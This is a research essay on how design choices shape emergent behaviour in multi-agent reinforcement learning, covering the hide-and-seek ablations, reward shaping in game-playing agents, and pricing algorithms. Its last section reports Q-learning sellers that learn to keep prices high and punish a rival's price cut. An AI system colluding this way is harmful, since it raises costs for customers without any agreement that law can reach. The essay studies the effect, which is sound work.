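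The pen might be the better plan because it needs less wall. To use invented sizes, a square fort six metres across needs 24 metres of wall, while a square pen two metres across needs only 8. The difference grows with the area the hiders have to protect, because the pen only has to be large enough for the seekers. If the seekers stood still at the start, as they do in the main game, they would also have been easy to enclose.

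The designers expected a different outcome, even though they knew the game better than anyone. The actual outcome seems easy to foresee when described this way, and someone outside the team might have foreseen it. But the designers' mistake is a reason to be cautious about calling the other strategies foreseeable too. Ramp use looks inevitable to a reader who has just been told about the ramps and what the seekers did with them, but a fort around the food may have looked just as inevitable before training.

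This evidence has the same weakness as the rest, because the team reported its expectation along with the result. It also doesn't show how confident the designers were or whether anyone had suggested the pen as an alternative. A designer who thought a fort 55% likely and a pen 30% likely would also have "expected" a fort, but would have had little reason to be surprised by a pen.

### Two sceptics and the team's reply

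Some researchers quoted in Quanta Magazine were less impressed. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, said it was nice to know such a thing was possible, but asked, "does it surprise us after Dota and StarCraft?" Agents in those games had already invented strategies good enough to beat professional players, and he saw no groundbreaking methods in the new work.

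His objection suggests that it wasn't news in 2019 that agents could invent strategies, but a particular strategy, such as box surfing or the pen around the seekers, could still have been surprising.

Igor Mordatch, one of the designers, replied that hide-and-seek was different because its players had room to grow, and said they taught themselves to make their own tools as well as to win. He found it hard to imagine an agent trained on Dota or Go going on to solve problems in the real world. His point about making tools is fair for the forts, which the hiders assembled from separate pieces, but weaker for the ramps, which came ready-made. Danny Lange of the video game company Unity Technologies, who admired the work, wondered whether such agents might one day invent a ladder, though these agents had no parts to build one from.

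Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether work of this kind is meant to imitate evolution, which fits a creature to one niche, or the ability of humans and other higher animals to deal with situations they have never met. OpenAI had some evidence on this from testing whether the trained agents' skills carried over to new tasks in the same simulated world. The trained agents did better than agents starting from scratch on many of the tasks, but not dramatically so, and they did not learn much faster. OpenAI noted that an agent could place objects precisely when building a shelter, yet could not use that skill elsewhere after a small amount of further training. It suspected that the agents had learned their skills in a tangled form that was difficult to adapt.

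For now, that puts the hide-and-seek agents much closer to Toussaint's first possibility than to his second. It also affects how much foresight to credit to a prediction of "tool use". The agents had habits that worked in one arena under one set of rules, so an observer who knew the rules had fewer possibilities to consider. If the agents had understood ramps in some general way, a good prediction would have had to allow for anything a ramp can do. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the agents were very far from anything the team would consider intelligent.

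The paper also describes the space of strategies in hide-and-seek as "inherently bounded". The team had once expected the game to stop at four strategies, and now thought it would probably not go beyond six unless someone extended the environment.

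## Does the hide-and-seek sequence survive changes to the environment?

OpenAI also retrained its agents in altered versions of the game, where they went through between two and six stages. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* calls the sequence "fairly robust" as long as the environment varies at random between episodes. The main version varied the number of agents on each team, the number and shapes of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls. The researchers gradually removed this variation and counted the stages that still appeared.

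| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | Random | Random | None | 2 (movable shields) |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 (movable shields) |
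| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Walls made the most difference. With random walls, even single agents playing with a fixed set of boxes went through all six stages. Without walls, teams of one to three agents went through four stages and single agents only two.

In two of the versions that stopped at two stages, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields instead of building forts. For the version with fixed starting positions, the paper gives only the number of stages.

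A shield probably served hiders better than a fort in those games. A lone seeker looks from one direction at a time, so a lone hider can stay out of sight by keeping one box between them. Two or three seekers can look from several sides at once, which makes a closed fort worth building. Walls also make forts easier to build, since a hider in a corner only has to close the open sides. The later stages built on forts, so they could not develop without them.

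The paper's own, more general explanation is that tool use is hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward. Random starting positions probably help in the same way as moving the box closer to the doorway did in the tag game, because an episode occasionally begins with a box almost where a hider needs it.

### Help for the learning algorithm

Other changes slowed the agents' progress through the sequence or stopped it partway. Giving each agent its own lock instead of a shared team lock, or lowering the minimum number of elongated boxes, could drastically increase the training needed, although the paper gives no figures for either.

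Batch size, the amount of experience the learning algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the network, also mattered. OpenAI's standard batch held 64,000 chunks of ten steps each. Halving it to 32,000 barely changed the number of episodes that agents needed to reach ramp defence. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, agents did not reach it within what OpenAI calls "the allotted number of episodes", so a longer run might have succeeded.

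The agents also relied on the network that estimated how many more points they could expect. Its estimate is called a value function, and for a state s it approximates

V(s) = E[R | s]

where R is the return from that point if the agent keeps to its current policy. OpenAI set the discount factor at 0.998, so a point earned 96 steps later, the length of the preparation phase, still counts for 83% of a point earned now. (With the 0.8 that spoiled the tag game, it would count for less than a billionth.) Training uses the value function as a yardstick for actions. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, the advantage of that action is

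A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose a hider in a finished fort turns round, which changes nothing. In this invented example, the hider can expect 100 more points if the ramps are locked far away, but −20 if a seeker is bringing a ramp. A value function with full information predicts the correct value in each case, so turning round has an advantage of zero. A value function limited to what the hider can see must predict the same value in both cases, which is 40 if they are equally common. Turning round then looks 60 points better than average in some episodes and 60 points worse in others. These errors cancel out only over many episodes, and until then they obscure the effects of actions that matter.

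When OpenAI trained with a value function that had no information about hidden objects and agents, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps on the same computing budget.

Some changes mattered much less. Agents with separate networks still reached all six stages, though they needed more experience. Attention is a mechanism that lets a network weigh the objects in view against one another. A simpler network without it needed more episodes to reach ramp defence but slightly less time.

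### Simpler rooms and added food

OpenAI also built a much simpler arena called the quadrant environment, which resembles the tag game. It has a room in one corner with one or two doors. Two boxes start inside the room, the seekers start outside it, and there is one ramp. The hiders learned to push the boxes into the doorways and lock them. The seekers then learned to use the ramp to get over the wall, and the hiders responded by pulling the ramp into the room before blocking the doorways.

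These are the first four stages of the main game, except that the defence differs because agents can't lock ramps in this arena. Box surfing was very unlikely to follow, because the hiders had taken the only ramp inside.

Another version added five food pellets in the middle of the arena. Hiders earned extra points for being near food they could see, but only while the whole team was hidden. OpenAI wanted to find out whether this would change where the hiders built their forts. The hiders built around the food, and the same four stages appeared.

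OpenAI then made the food move. In an open area with three hiders, two seekers and eight elongated boxes, a pellet disappeared when a hider came close, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. To keep eating out of the seekers' sight, the hiders needed a fort around the whole square. They learned to build one after about 45 billion samples of experience when the square was a fifth as wide as the arena, and after 15 billion when it was a sixth as wide. When the square was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

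A fort around the largest square needs only 25% more wall than one around the middle-sized square, so a modest change in the square's size was enough to determine whether the behaviour appeared at all. Readers would think that hiders reliably learn to enclose their food if they had seen only the smallest square, and that they don't if they had seen only the largest.

Changes made after training were less disruptive. Agents trained with two ramps lost reward only gradually when they faced three or four. The same happened when OpenAI used four to six hiders instead of the usual one to three. This suggests that the strategies still worked in somewhat larger games, but not that agents would have discovered them there.

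### Reruns outside OpenAI

OpenAI published the code for its environments but not the large-scale system it used to train the agents, which makes an exact rerun difficult. In May 2024 someone asked on the code's *Issues* page whether anyone could reproduce the hide-and-seek training, but the question isn't evidence that anyone had tried and failed.

The closest rerun is *SRL* (2023), in which Mei, Fu and colleagues at Tsinghua University used hide-and-seek to test their own large-scale training system. They reported reaching the same solution as OpenAI up to five times faster. The four stages they list end with the hiders locking the ramps, so the rerun supports the sequence as far as ramp defence but not box surfing. It is only partly independent, because Yi Wu is an author of both *SRL* and OpenAI's paper.

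Wu also co-wrote *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which reports a rerun in a smaller quadrant arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Its method reproduced all four quadrant stages with half the samples that ordinary self-play needed, by starting many episodes from situations that agents had already visited and could quickly learn more from.

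They explain the benefit with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player scores only by winning n rounds in a row. If both sides play at random, this happens once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds. If training starts with the final round and works backwards, the experience needed grows in proportion to n instead of 3ⁿ. In hide-and-seek, the method more often starts hiders near the box while they are learning to build forts. This automates a curriculum that a designer might otherwise write by hand.

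Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, copied the environment much more loosely. Their agents can fly, so they left out ramps and gave the hiders doors and windows to block. They also trained the hiders through four levels of difficulty and rewarded them for closing a door or window. The seekers learned to chase, which Kamal and his co-authors count as "running and chasing", and the hiders learned to shut themselves in, which they count as "fort building". Without the four levels, the hiders only ran away.

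This is weak evidence about OpenAI's result, because blocking a doorway is directly rewarded here. Kamal and colleagues also say that their hiders learned to build a shelter in 2.3 million steps, against 25 million for OpenAI's. This comparison is mistaken because OpenAI's figure counts episodes, and is equivalent to about six billion steps. The test Kamal and colleagues ran without the four levels lasted only 3.3 million steps, too few to show much about whether hiders need a curriculum.

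Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game in Madrona, a simulation engine that runs thousands of games at once on one graphics card. Their version simulates 1.9 million steps per second. They estimated that one card could complete the 115 billion steps needed for the whole sequence, which they count as seven stages rather than six, in about a day and a half. This estimate is a projection from the engine's speed and some preliminary training tests, not a result from agents that learned the stages.

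Box surfing depended on how OpenAI's simulator moved the agents. Madrona has its own physics code, so a full training run there would be a good test of the behaviour. By Shacklett and colleagues' estimate, cost should no longer be much of an obstacle, but a completed rerun from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find, and the evidence for box surfing still seems to come only from OpenAI.

### Dependence on design and foresight

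The sequence as a whole doesn't look like a fluke. It recurred in three independent runs of the main game, a small number, but all six stages also appeared with single agents and with a fixed set of boxes. The first four also appeared without walls, in the quadrant arena, with food in the middle, and in the two Tsinghua reruns. The evidence is weakest for box surfing and surf defence, the two stages that surprised the designers, because they appeared only with random walls.

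The same experiments show how much the designers' preparation helped. Removing the walls, the shared locks or the value function's extra information made the sequence shorter or slower. The paper's conclusion attributes the result to simple game rules, competition and standard learning algorithms at scale, which leaves out much of this help. This doesn't conflict with the finding that the sequence recurs, since good preparation is one reason a result recurs.

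This doesn't show that the designers foresaw the outcome, because foresight depends on what they believed before training. OpenAI wrote the movement rule that made box surfing possible but didn't foresee box surfing. Giving the value function full information is an even clearer example. Other researchers had already done the same in unrelated tasks, so the choice shows that the designers wanted training to work, not that they had ramp defence in mind.

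Even someone who knew what the sequence depended on could have mispredicted the next variant. With random walls, reducing the teams to single agents did not lower the number of stages reached. With teams of one to three agents, removing the walls lowered it by two. If these effects were additive, single agents without walls would have reached four stages, but they reached only two.

The version with food that stayed in place comes closer to showing foresight. OpenAI says it added the food to see whether the hiders would move their forts, so the designers had that behaviour in mind, at least as a possibility. The evidence for this is the stated purpose rather than the result, because the forts would have depended on the food just as much if OpenAI had added it for another reason. But a stated purpose doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. In the food-protection game the designers also had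 a fort in mind, and the hiders penned in the seekers instead.

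## How did shaped rewards and curricula prepare other game results?

In hide-and-seek, the reward depended on who could see whom, and agents received none for intermediate steps. Agents in other famous game results were rewarded for such steps, including staying upright, running towards a ball and collecting gold. Their designers usually defend these rewards as a way to speed up learning without telling the agents which tactics to use. Experiments that removed or changed the rewards support only part of that defence.

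### Points for standing up

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated players, either humanoids or four-legged "ants", in four one-against-one games. In the first, two players face each other and each tries to reach the far side first. In the second, a blocker tries to stop a runner. The third is sumo wrestling, where a player wins by knocking its opponent down or out of the ring, and the fourth is a penalty shoot-out. In most cases the winner got 1,000 points and the loser got −1,000.

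The main claim was that competition can produce "behaviors that are far more complex than the environment itself". Blockers learned to raise a hand, and runners learned to duck. In one run of the sumo game, a wrestler learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right to fool the goalkeeper.

A humanoid that can't stand will almost never win any of these games by accident. (OpenAI avoided this problem in hide-and-seek because its simulator pushed the agents along directly.) So Bansal and colleagues added an exploration reward, which paid for basic movement at every step, and faded it out as training went on. At step t of a game, the agent received

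rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ) · 1[t = T] · R

where

- sₜ is the exploration reward for that step;
- R is the competition reward, such as 1,000 for a win;
- T is the last step of the game;
- 1[t = T] equals 1 on the last step and 0 on every other step, so R arrives only at the end;
- αₜ is the weight on the exploration reward, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 during the early part of training.

The fade lasted 500 rounds in most of the games and 1,000 in the shoot-out, typically 10–15% of training. At 409,600 steps per round, 500 rounds is about 205 million steps.

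When α is 1, a humanoid wrestler gets no reward for winning. It earns 5 points for each step it is upright and loses 5 for each step it is down. It also loses points for distance from the centre of the ring, effort and impacts. Halfway through the fade, a wrestler that stayed upright for a whole 200-step bout would earn 500 points for standing, before deductions, and another 500 if it won. By the end of the fade, the reward depends only on the result.

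The wrestlers therefore learned to stand and to head for the middle before they had much reason to wrestle. They were likely to meet there, and since each lost 1,000 points for a draw, they also had a reason to fight. A reader of these rules could have predicted a lot of shoving in the centre of the ring, though probably not the sidestep at its edge.

Some of the shaping rewards were permanent. A goalkeeper that stopped a goal got an extra 500 points if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues say these bonuses led to "more realistic looking defending behaviors", so they were rewarding a style of goalkeeping they already had in mind. They also list defending with arms and legs among the skills that the agents learned. They point out that many of the complex behaviours have no corresponding term in the exploration reward. This is true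 of ducking and feinting, but touching the ball was directly rewarded.

The shoot-out also needed a curriculum. The agents could not learn to kick when the ball and the players started in widely varying positions, and with no variation they learned a kick that worked for only one position of the ball. Bansal and colleagues solved this by starting with a little variation and gradually adding more.

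### How a temporary bonus can decide the outcome

Bansal and colleagues gave their agents an exploration reward only early in training, but in some games a reward that ends early can still affect the final behaviour.

The best-known safe form of shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell, who published it in 1999. It is the shaping formula from the tag game, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score for each state. Over a whole game, each state's score enters once as a payment and once as a charge, so everything cancels except the two ends:

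F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where the last term on the left is the payment for the final move. If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of the game, the total is −Φ(s₀). No choice of action can change that, which is why, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains, the best policy stays the same.

With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that no other form of shaping can guarantee this in every game.

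But many games have more than one equilibrium, and these proofs don't determine which one the learners reach. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that potential-based shaping may make a group of agents perform better or worse, depending on the situation and the designer's choice of Φ. It adds that the theory requires the shaping and the learning algorithm to use the same discount factor γ, and that some algorithms that use deep neural networks have no proven guarantee of finding the best policy anyway.

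A stag hunt shows how much the choice between equilibria can matter. Two hunters simultaneously choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The game has two equilibria, one where both choose stag and one where both choose hare.

If the partner chooses stag with probability p, stag pays 4p on average, so it beats hare when

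4p > 3, or p > 0.75.

Suppose two learners each start by choosing stag 60% of the time, and after every round of training they move five percentage points towards whichever choice gives the higher average reward. At 60%, stag gives an average of 2.4 and hare gives 3, so both learners shift towards hare until they always choose it.

Now suppose the designer pays a bonus of 1 to anyone who chooses stag. The condition becomes

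4p + 1 > 3, or p > 0.5.

When the learners choose stag 60% of the time, it now yields 3.4, so they move towards stag instead. After four rounds they choose it 80% of the time. The designer can then remove the bonus, because stag yields 3.2 without it, and the learners continue until they always choose stag. Had the designer removed the bonus after two rounds, at 70%, stag would have yielded only 2.8 and the learners would have gone back to hare.

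The bonus, and the round in which it ended, decided whether the hunters learned to cooperate. The final reward has only the original payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, so someone who saw that reward and the trained hunters, but not the training history, might conclude that the hunters had discovered cooperation unaided.

This bonus is not potential-based, because it rewards an action. It leaves the final game's equilibria unchanged only because it has ended by then. Potential-based shaping could have a similar effect in a longer hunt if Φ were higher near the stag. A hunter would be rewarded as soon as it walked towards the stag and penalised only later, so early in training it might head for the stag more often, which would make stag a better choice for its partner. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes another method, which lowers a shaping reward's weight to zero during training so that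 the agent ends up optimising the original reward. The stag bonus also disappears, but the learners still reach an outcome they would not have reached without it.

The example applies less to a two-player game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. All the equilibria of such a game are worth the same to each player, although a temporary bonus might still affect a player's style. Teammates are more like the two hunters. In football, for instance, passing only makes sense if a teammate is likely to run onto the ball.

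### Rewards that evolve

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained agents to play two-a-side football. Each player was a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. The agents first moved at random, then learned to chase the ball, and eventually passed to each other.

Untrained players rarely score goals, so Liu and colleagues added two shaping rewards. One rewarded a player for its speed towards the ball, and the other for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. They adjusted the weights on these rewards through population-based training, in which 32 agents learned side by side. When an agent had an expected win rate below 47% against another, it copied the stronger agent's network and some of its settings, including the reward weights, with occasional random changes.

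Match results determined which agents the others copied. The reward weight for running towards the ball soon fell, much as α had in the wrestling games, but without a preset schedule. The penalty for conceding a goal fell towards zero at first and rose again late in training, so the agents learned to score before they learned to defend.

The total number of passes stayed flat throughout, but passes of more than ten metres became much more common. Liu and colleagues also tested a player with the ball, two opponents in front of it, and a teammate waiting on the left or the right. After 5 billion steps of training, an agent made 0 successful passes in 100 attempts with the teammate on one side, and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, the figures were 76 and 56.

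Neither shaping reward involves a teammate. Rewarding speed towards the ball even works against passing, because it draws both players to the same place. Passing is therefore a good example of a tactic that the shaping did not specify. The designers did simplify the game in other ways, by preventing collisions between players, which ruled out fouls, and by having the simulator throw the ball back in automatically whenever it went out. The agents learned only from playing one another, without recordings of human players.

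*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used a similar method for Capture the Flag, played in a modified version of Quake III Arena. A team scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. The trained agents won more often than strong human players. On average, a team of two agents captured 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. The agents' tactics included waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, following a teammate who was carrying the flag, and defending their own base. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that "complex and surprising high-level intelligent artificial behaviour emerged".

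Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents using rewards for 13 kinds of event. The game's standard scoring gives a player 6 points for capturing the flag, 1 for picking it up and 2 for tagging an opponent who has it. The researchers let each agent have its own weights for the 13 kinds of event, and evolved those weights according to who won. But they decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, and started every good event with a positive weight and every bad one with a negative weight. Later changes raised or lowered a weight by 20%, so evolution could shrink the penalty for being tagged but never turn it into a reward.

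The paper says that the agents learned from "single bits of feedback about game outcomes". This is true of the evolutionary process, which used only who won, but within each agent's lifetime, learning depended on the 13 events. The agents also trained on two other tasks, predicting rewards and learning to change what appeared on the screen. They did not learn from human play, and scripted opponents appeared only in the evaluation.

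The reward weights may explain one of the tactics, home defence. Late in training, the penalty for letting the opponents capture the flag doubled, and home defence became more common at about the same time. The reward had no term for standing guard, but guarding the flag is an obvious response to a growing penalty for losing it. The population had presumably kept the larger penalty because agents that had it won more games.

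### Gold, towers and scripts in Dota 2

OpenAI Five had the most detailed reward of the four systems. It controlled all five heroes on a Dota 2 team, which wins by destroying a structure in the other side's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and later that month it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that OpenAI Five relied on large group fights and moved heroes around the map much more often than people do.

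The designers wrote the reward at the start of the project, using what they knew about the game, and later made only minor changes. Each hero got 5 points for a win and lost 1 for dying. Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base, earned 6 points, and destroying a defensive tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5. Heroes also got small amounts for gold, experience and health. Lanes are the main routes across the map, and a hero lost 0.15 points for each second spent in the wrong one.

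During each game, all these rewards except the one for winning shrank to 60% of their value every ten minutes. Destroying a barracks after 30 minutes was therefore worth 1.3 points, while winning was still worth 5. Unlike the exploration reward in the wrestling games, these rewards returned to full value at the start of every game and never faded out over the course of training.

OpenAI says it modelled OpenAI Five's reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that the method's guarantees do not apply. For example, a potential-based reward would take points back when a hero lost its gold, but OpenAI Five's heroes kept the points.

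Another formula controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is a setting that OpenAI calls team spirit. Suppose one hero collects 300 gold, worth 1.8 points, and the others earn nothing. With τ at 0.3, that hero gets about 1.37 points and each teammate gets 0.11. With τ at 1, all five get 0.36. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so the heroes first got clearer feedback on their own actions and later learned to act for the team. This was a curriculum in the reward.

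Scripts decided which items to buy, which abilities to improve and which items to keep ready for use, and they controlled the courier that delivers items. The system could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and in some matches, including the one against the world champions, a separate program chose its line-up. OpenAI varied the items during training using records of what people usually buy for each hero, and it says this was its only use of data from human games. The scripts also contained human knowledge, and some imitated normal human play.

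OpenAI made the game its agents trained on more complicated over ten months by adding features one by one. It says this was ordinary engineering rather than an attempt to design a curriculum, but the agents still went from a simpler game to a harder one. OpenAI later trained a new system, Rerun, on the final version from the start, to check how much time it had saved by updating OpenAI Five after each change instead of starting again. After two months, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, which suggests that the game did not need to grow gradually. Rerun still used the shaped reward and an increasing τ.

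### What the ablations say about the designers' defence

All four projects also trained agents with a different reward:

| Game | Change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrestling and kicking | Exploration reward never faded | Agents lost to those trained with the fade |
| Football | No shaping rewards | Slower early learning, and last of five teams in a tournament |
| Capture the Flag | Points only for the final result | No learning |
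| Dota 2 | Points only for the final result | Much slower learning, but still better than a scripted opponent |

The Dota 2 result is the best evidence for the designers' defence. On OpenAI's rating scale, random play scores 0, the scripted opponent about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. Agents rewarded only for the game's outcome reached 155, which surprised OpenAI. They had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game, so large group fights did not depend on rewards for gold or towers.

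However, the same agents played the opening less well, and OpenAI says its shaped reward probably influenced the main system's style. The experiment was also small and kept the scripts. It shows that agents could learn a good deal from the game's result alone, but not that they would eventually have played like OpenAI Five.

In Capture the Flag, two versions of a simpler agent differed only in their reward. One got points for events such as picking up the flag and learned to play reasonably well, while the other got points only for the final result and learned nothing. The second agent might have learned with far more than the roughly 450,000 games in a training run. But if shaping determines whether there is any behaviour to report, it does more than speed up learning.

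Rewards alone do not explain every tactic in that game. Jaderberg and colleagues saw agents wait in the opponents' base only when the agents had a network with two parts working at different speeds. Agents without this network did not learn to do so, even though their rewards also evolved. A reader who knew only the list of 13 events would have had trouble predicting which agents would learn the tactic.

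The football comparison is harder to interpret because it is based on match results. It shows that shaping helped teams win, but not whether teams without it would have learned to pass.

Bansal and colleagues tested the opposite change, keeping the exploration reward throughout training. Sumo wrestlers then only stood and moved towards the centre, and kickers carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. They say the reward was crucial for learning, but give no figures for agents trained without it. A shaping reward can therefore nearly determine tactics if it stays, and fading it out allowed other tactics to develop.

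They conclude that the behaviours came mostly from competition, and they found some further evidence by putting a sumo-trained humanoid in a simulated wind, which it had never encountered, and comparing it with a humanoid trained only to walk. In the weakest wind tested, the wrestler stayed up for 372 steps on average and the walker for 179. Basic movement training alone apparently didn't teach the wrestler's level of balance.

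These tests still can't rule out the kind of influence that the stag bonus had. Agents whose temporary reward drew them to the centre of the ring may have learned a different style of wrestling from agents whose temporary reward drew them towards their opponent, even with the same final reward. To find out, researchers could train groups of agents with different temporary rewards, fade those rewards to zero, and compare the tactics that remain. None of the four papers reports a clean test of this kind.

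The defence is therefore right that the shaping rewards did not specify ducking, passing or waiting in the enemy base, but the claim that shaping had no effect on which tactics appeared is much less secure. The rewards are also evidence of what designers expected, because people tend to reward steps they think will be useful. OpenAI's designers rewarded agents for destroying towers, so they can hardly have been surprised when the agents attacked towers. Nothing in the rewards suggests that Bansal and colleagues expected a runner to duck, but they may have expected it anyway, since designers don't necessarily reward every behaviour they expect.

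### Recent work that spells out its shaping

Some newer projects state their shaping terms in enough detail for a reader to make such judgements. *MARS-RA* (2026), a training method for teams of cooperating agents, scores how much each agent contributes and turns the scores into a potential ψ. Since the scores change during training, ψ depends on the time t as well as the state s:

F = γψ(s′, t′) − ψ(s, t)

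where s′ and t′ are the next state and time. A separate number, ρ, sets how much this payment counts relative to the reward from the environment. *MARS-RA* relies on a later proof by Devlin and Kudenko that equilibria survive even when the potential changes over time. As in the stag hunt, that leaves open which equilibrium the team will reach.

*HARL-A* (2025) returns to sumo with teams of simulated robots and uses a separate reward for each of three training stages. A four-legged robot first learns to walk, with a bonus for reaching a target and a further reward that grows as it gets closer. Each robot then practises alone by pushing a block out of the arena. The teams meet only in the last stage, where the reward depends on which team leaves the ring and a draw earns nothing. A robot that shoves its opponent out of the ring in *HARL-A* is using a skill it has already practised on a block,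 whereas Bansal and colleagues did not reward their wrestlers for pushing anything before the contest began.

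## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude, or do their settings decide it?

Design choices are easier to test with pricing algorithms than with the games, because a simulated market takes little enough compute to run thousands of times. Several groups of economists have repeated one another's experiments with different settings.

The question is whether firms that let learning programs set their prices will end up with high prices, even though nobody told the programs to cooperate and the programs never communicate. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so it might not cover such a case. Economists usually call high prices collusion only when sellers maintain them through reward and punishment, so that a seller who undercuts a rival loses more from the rival's response than it gained from the cut.

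### Two sellers and a table of prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers with similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period, each seller chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, at the same time as the other, and its reward is its profit. A seller remembers only the two prices from the previous period, which is enough to respond to a price cut.

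The sellers use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. There are 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 prices to choose from, so the table has 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from charging price a after the pair of past prices s. When a seller charges a, earns profit π and moves to a new pair s′, it updates that one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

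where the maximum is over all prices a′ that it could charge next. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. In the main experiment α is 0.15 and γ is 0.95. Suppose the entry for a price of 1.78 is 6.00, the seller charges that price and earns 0.32, and the best entry for the next period is 6.20. The new entry is

0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.03

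and the other 3,374 entries stay as they were.

A seller also has to try prices that look bad. In period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise charges the price with the highest entry. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so this probability falls from 100% at the start to 67% after 100,000 periods and less than 2% after a million.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

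Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what each seller earns when neither could do better in a single period by changing its price. The monopoly profit is what each earns when they set prices to maximise their joint profit. The demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, with a profit of 0.2229 per seller, and a monopoly price of about 1.92, with a profit of 0.3375. If both charge 1.78, each earns 0.3230, so

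Δ = (0.3230 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.87

Prices that are only two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level therefore capture 87% of the extra profit.

### What the sellers learned

In 1,000 runs of the main experiment, the average profit gain was 85%. Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, and the average gain stayed between 70% and 90%, so neither a lucky seed nor a carefully chosen learning rate can explain the result.

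To find out why the sellers didn't undercut each other, the researchers waited until training had finished and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. The cut reduced the first seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both sellers went even lower before recovering. This further drop is consistent with punishment, since prices that were simply returning to their earlier level would be unlikely to fall first.

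The researchers also changed the market and the sellers' settings:

| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| 100 allowed prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Prices allowed down to just below cost | Above 60% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| γ of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

The last row is the most informative. A seller with a low γ gives little weight to future punishment, so collusion shouldn't work, and it largely disappeared. Up to 12 of the remaining 16 points could come from the gaps between allowed prices. Sellers with no memory also priced almost competitively. These checks are good evidence that the high prices in the main experiment depended on the threat of punishment.

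The range of allowed prices also contributed to the gain. In the main experiment, 13 of the 15 prices were above the competitive level, and allowing lower ones reduced the gain. The number of allowed prices can also change what sellers learn. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) studied sellers that take turns setting prices. With few allowed prices they learned to collude, but with more they increasingly settled into price cycles, still above the competitive level.

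Even with identical settings, the sellers did not always learn the same strategy. Both settled on the same constant price in only 28% of the main runs, and in about half of the runs each seller's strategy was the best response to the other's. An observer might have predicted high prices without knowing what they would be or exactly how the sellers would defend them.

### High prices without punishment

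Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found high prices among sellers that could not have been colluding in the economists' sense. Two sellers offered identical products. The seller with the lower price got all the customers, and the two split the market if their prices were equal. The product cost 2 to make, and the monopoly price was 10. The sellers had no memory of past prices and cared only about current profit, so neither could threaten the other. Economic theory predicts a price just above 2 under these conditions.

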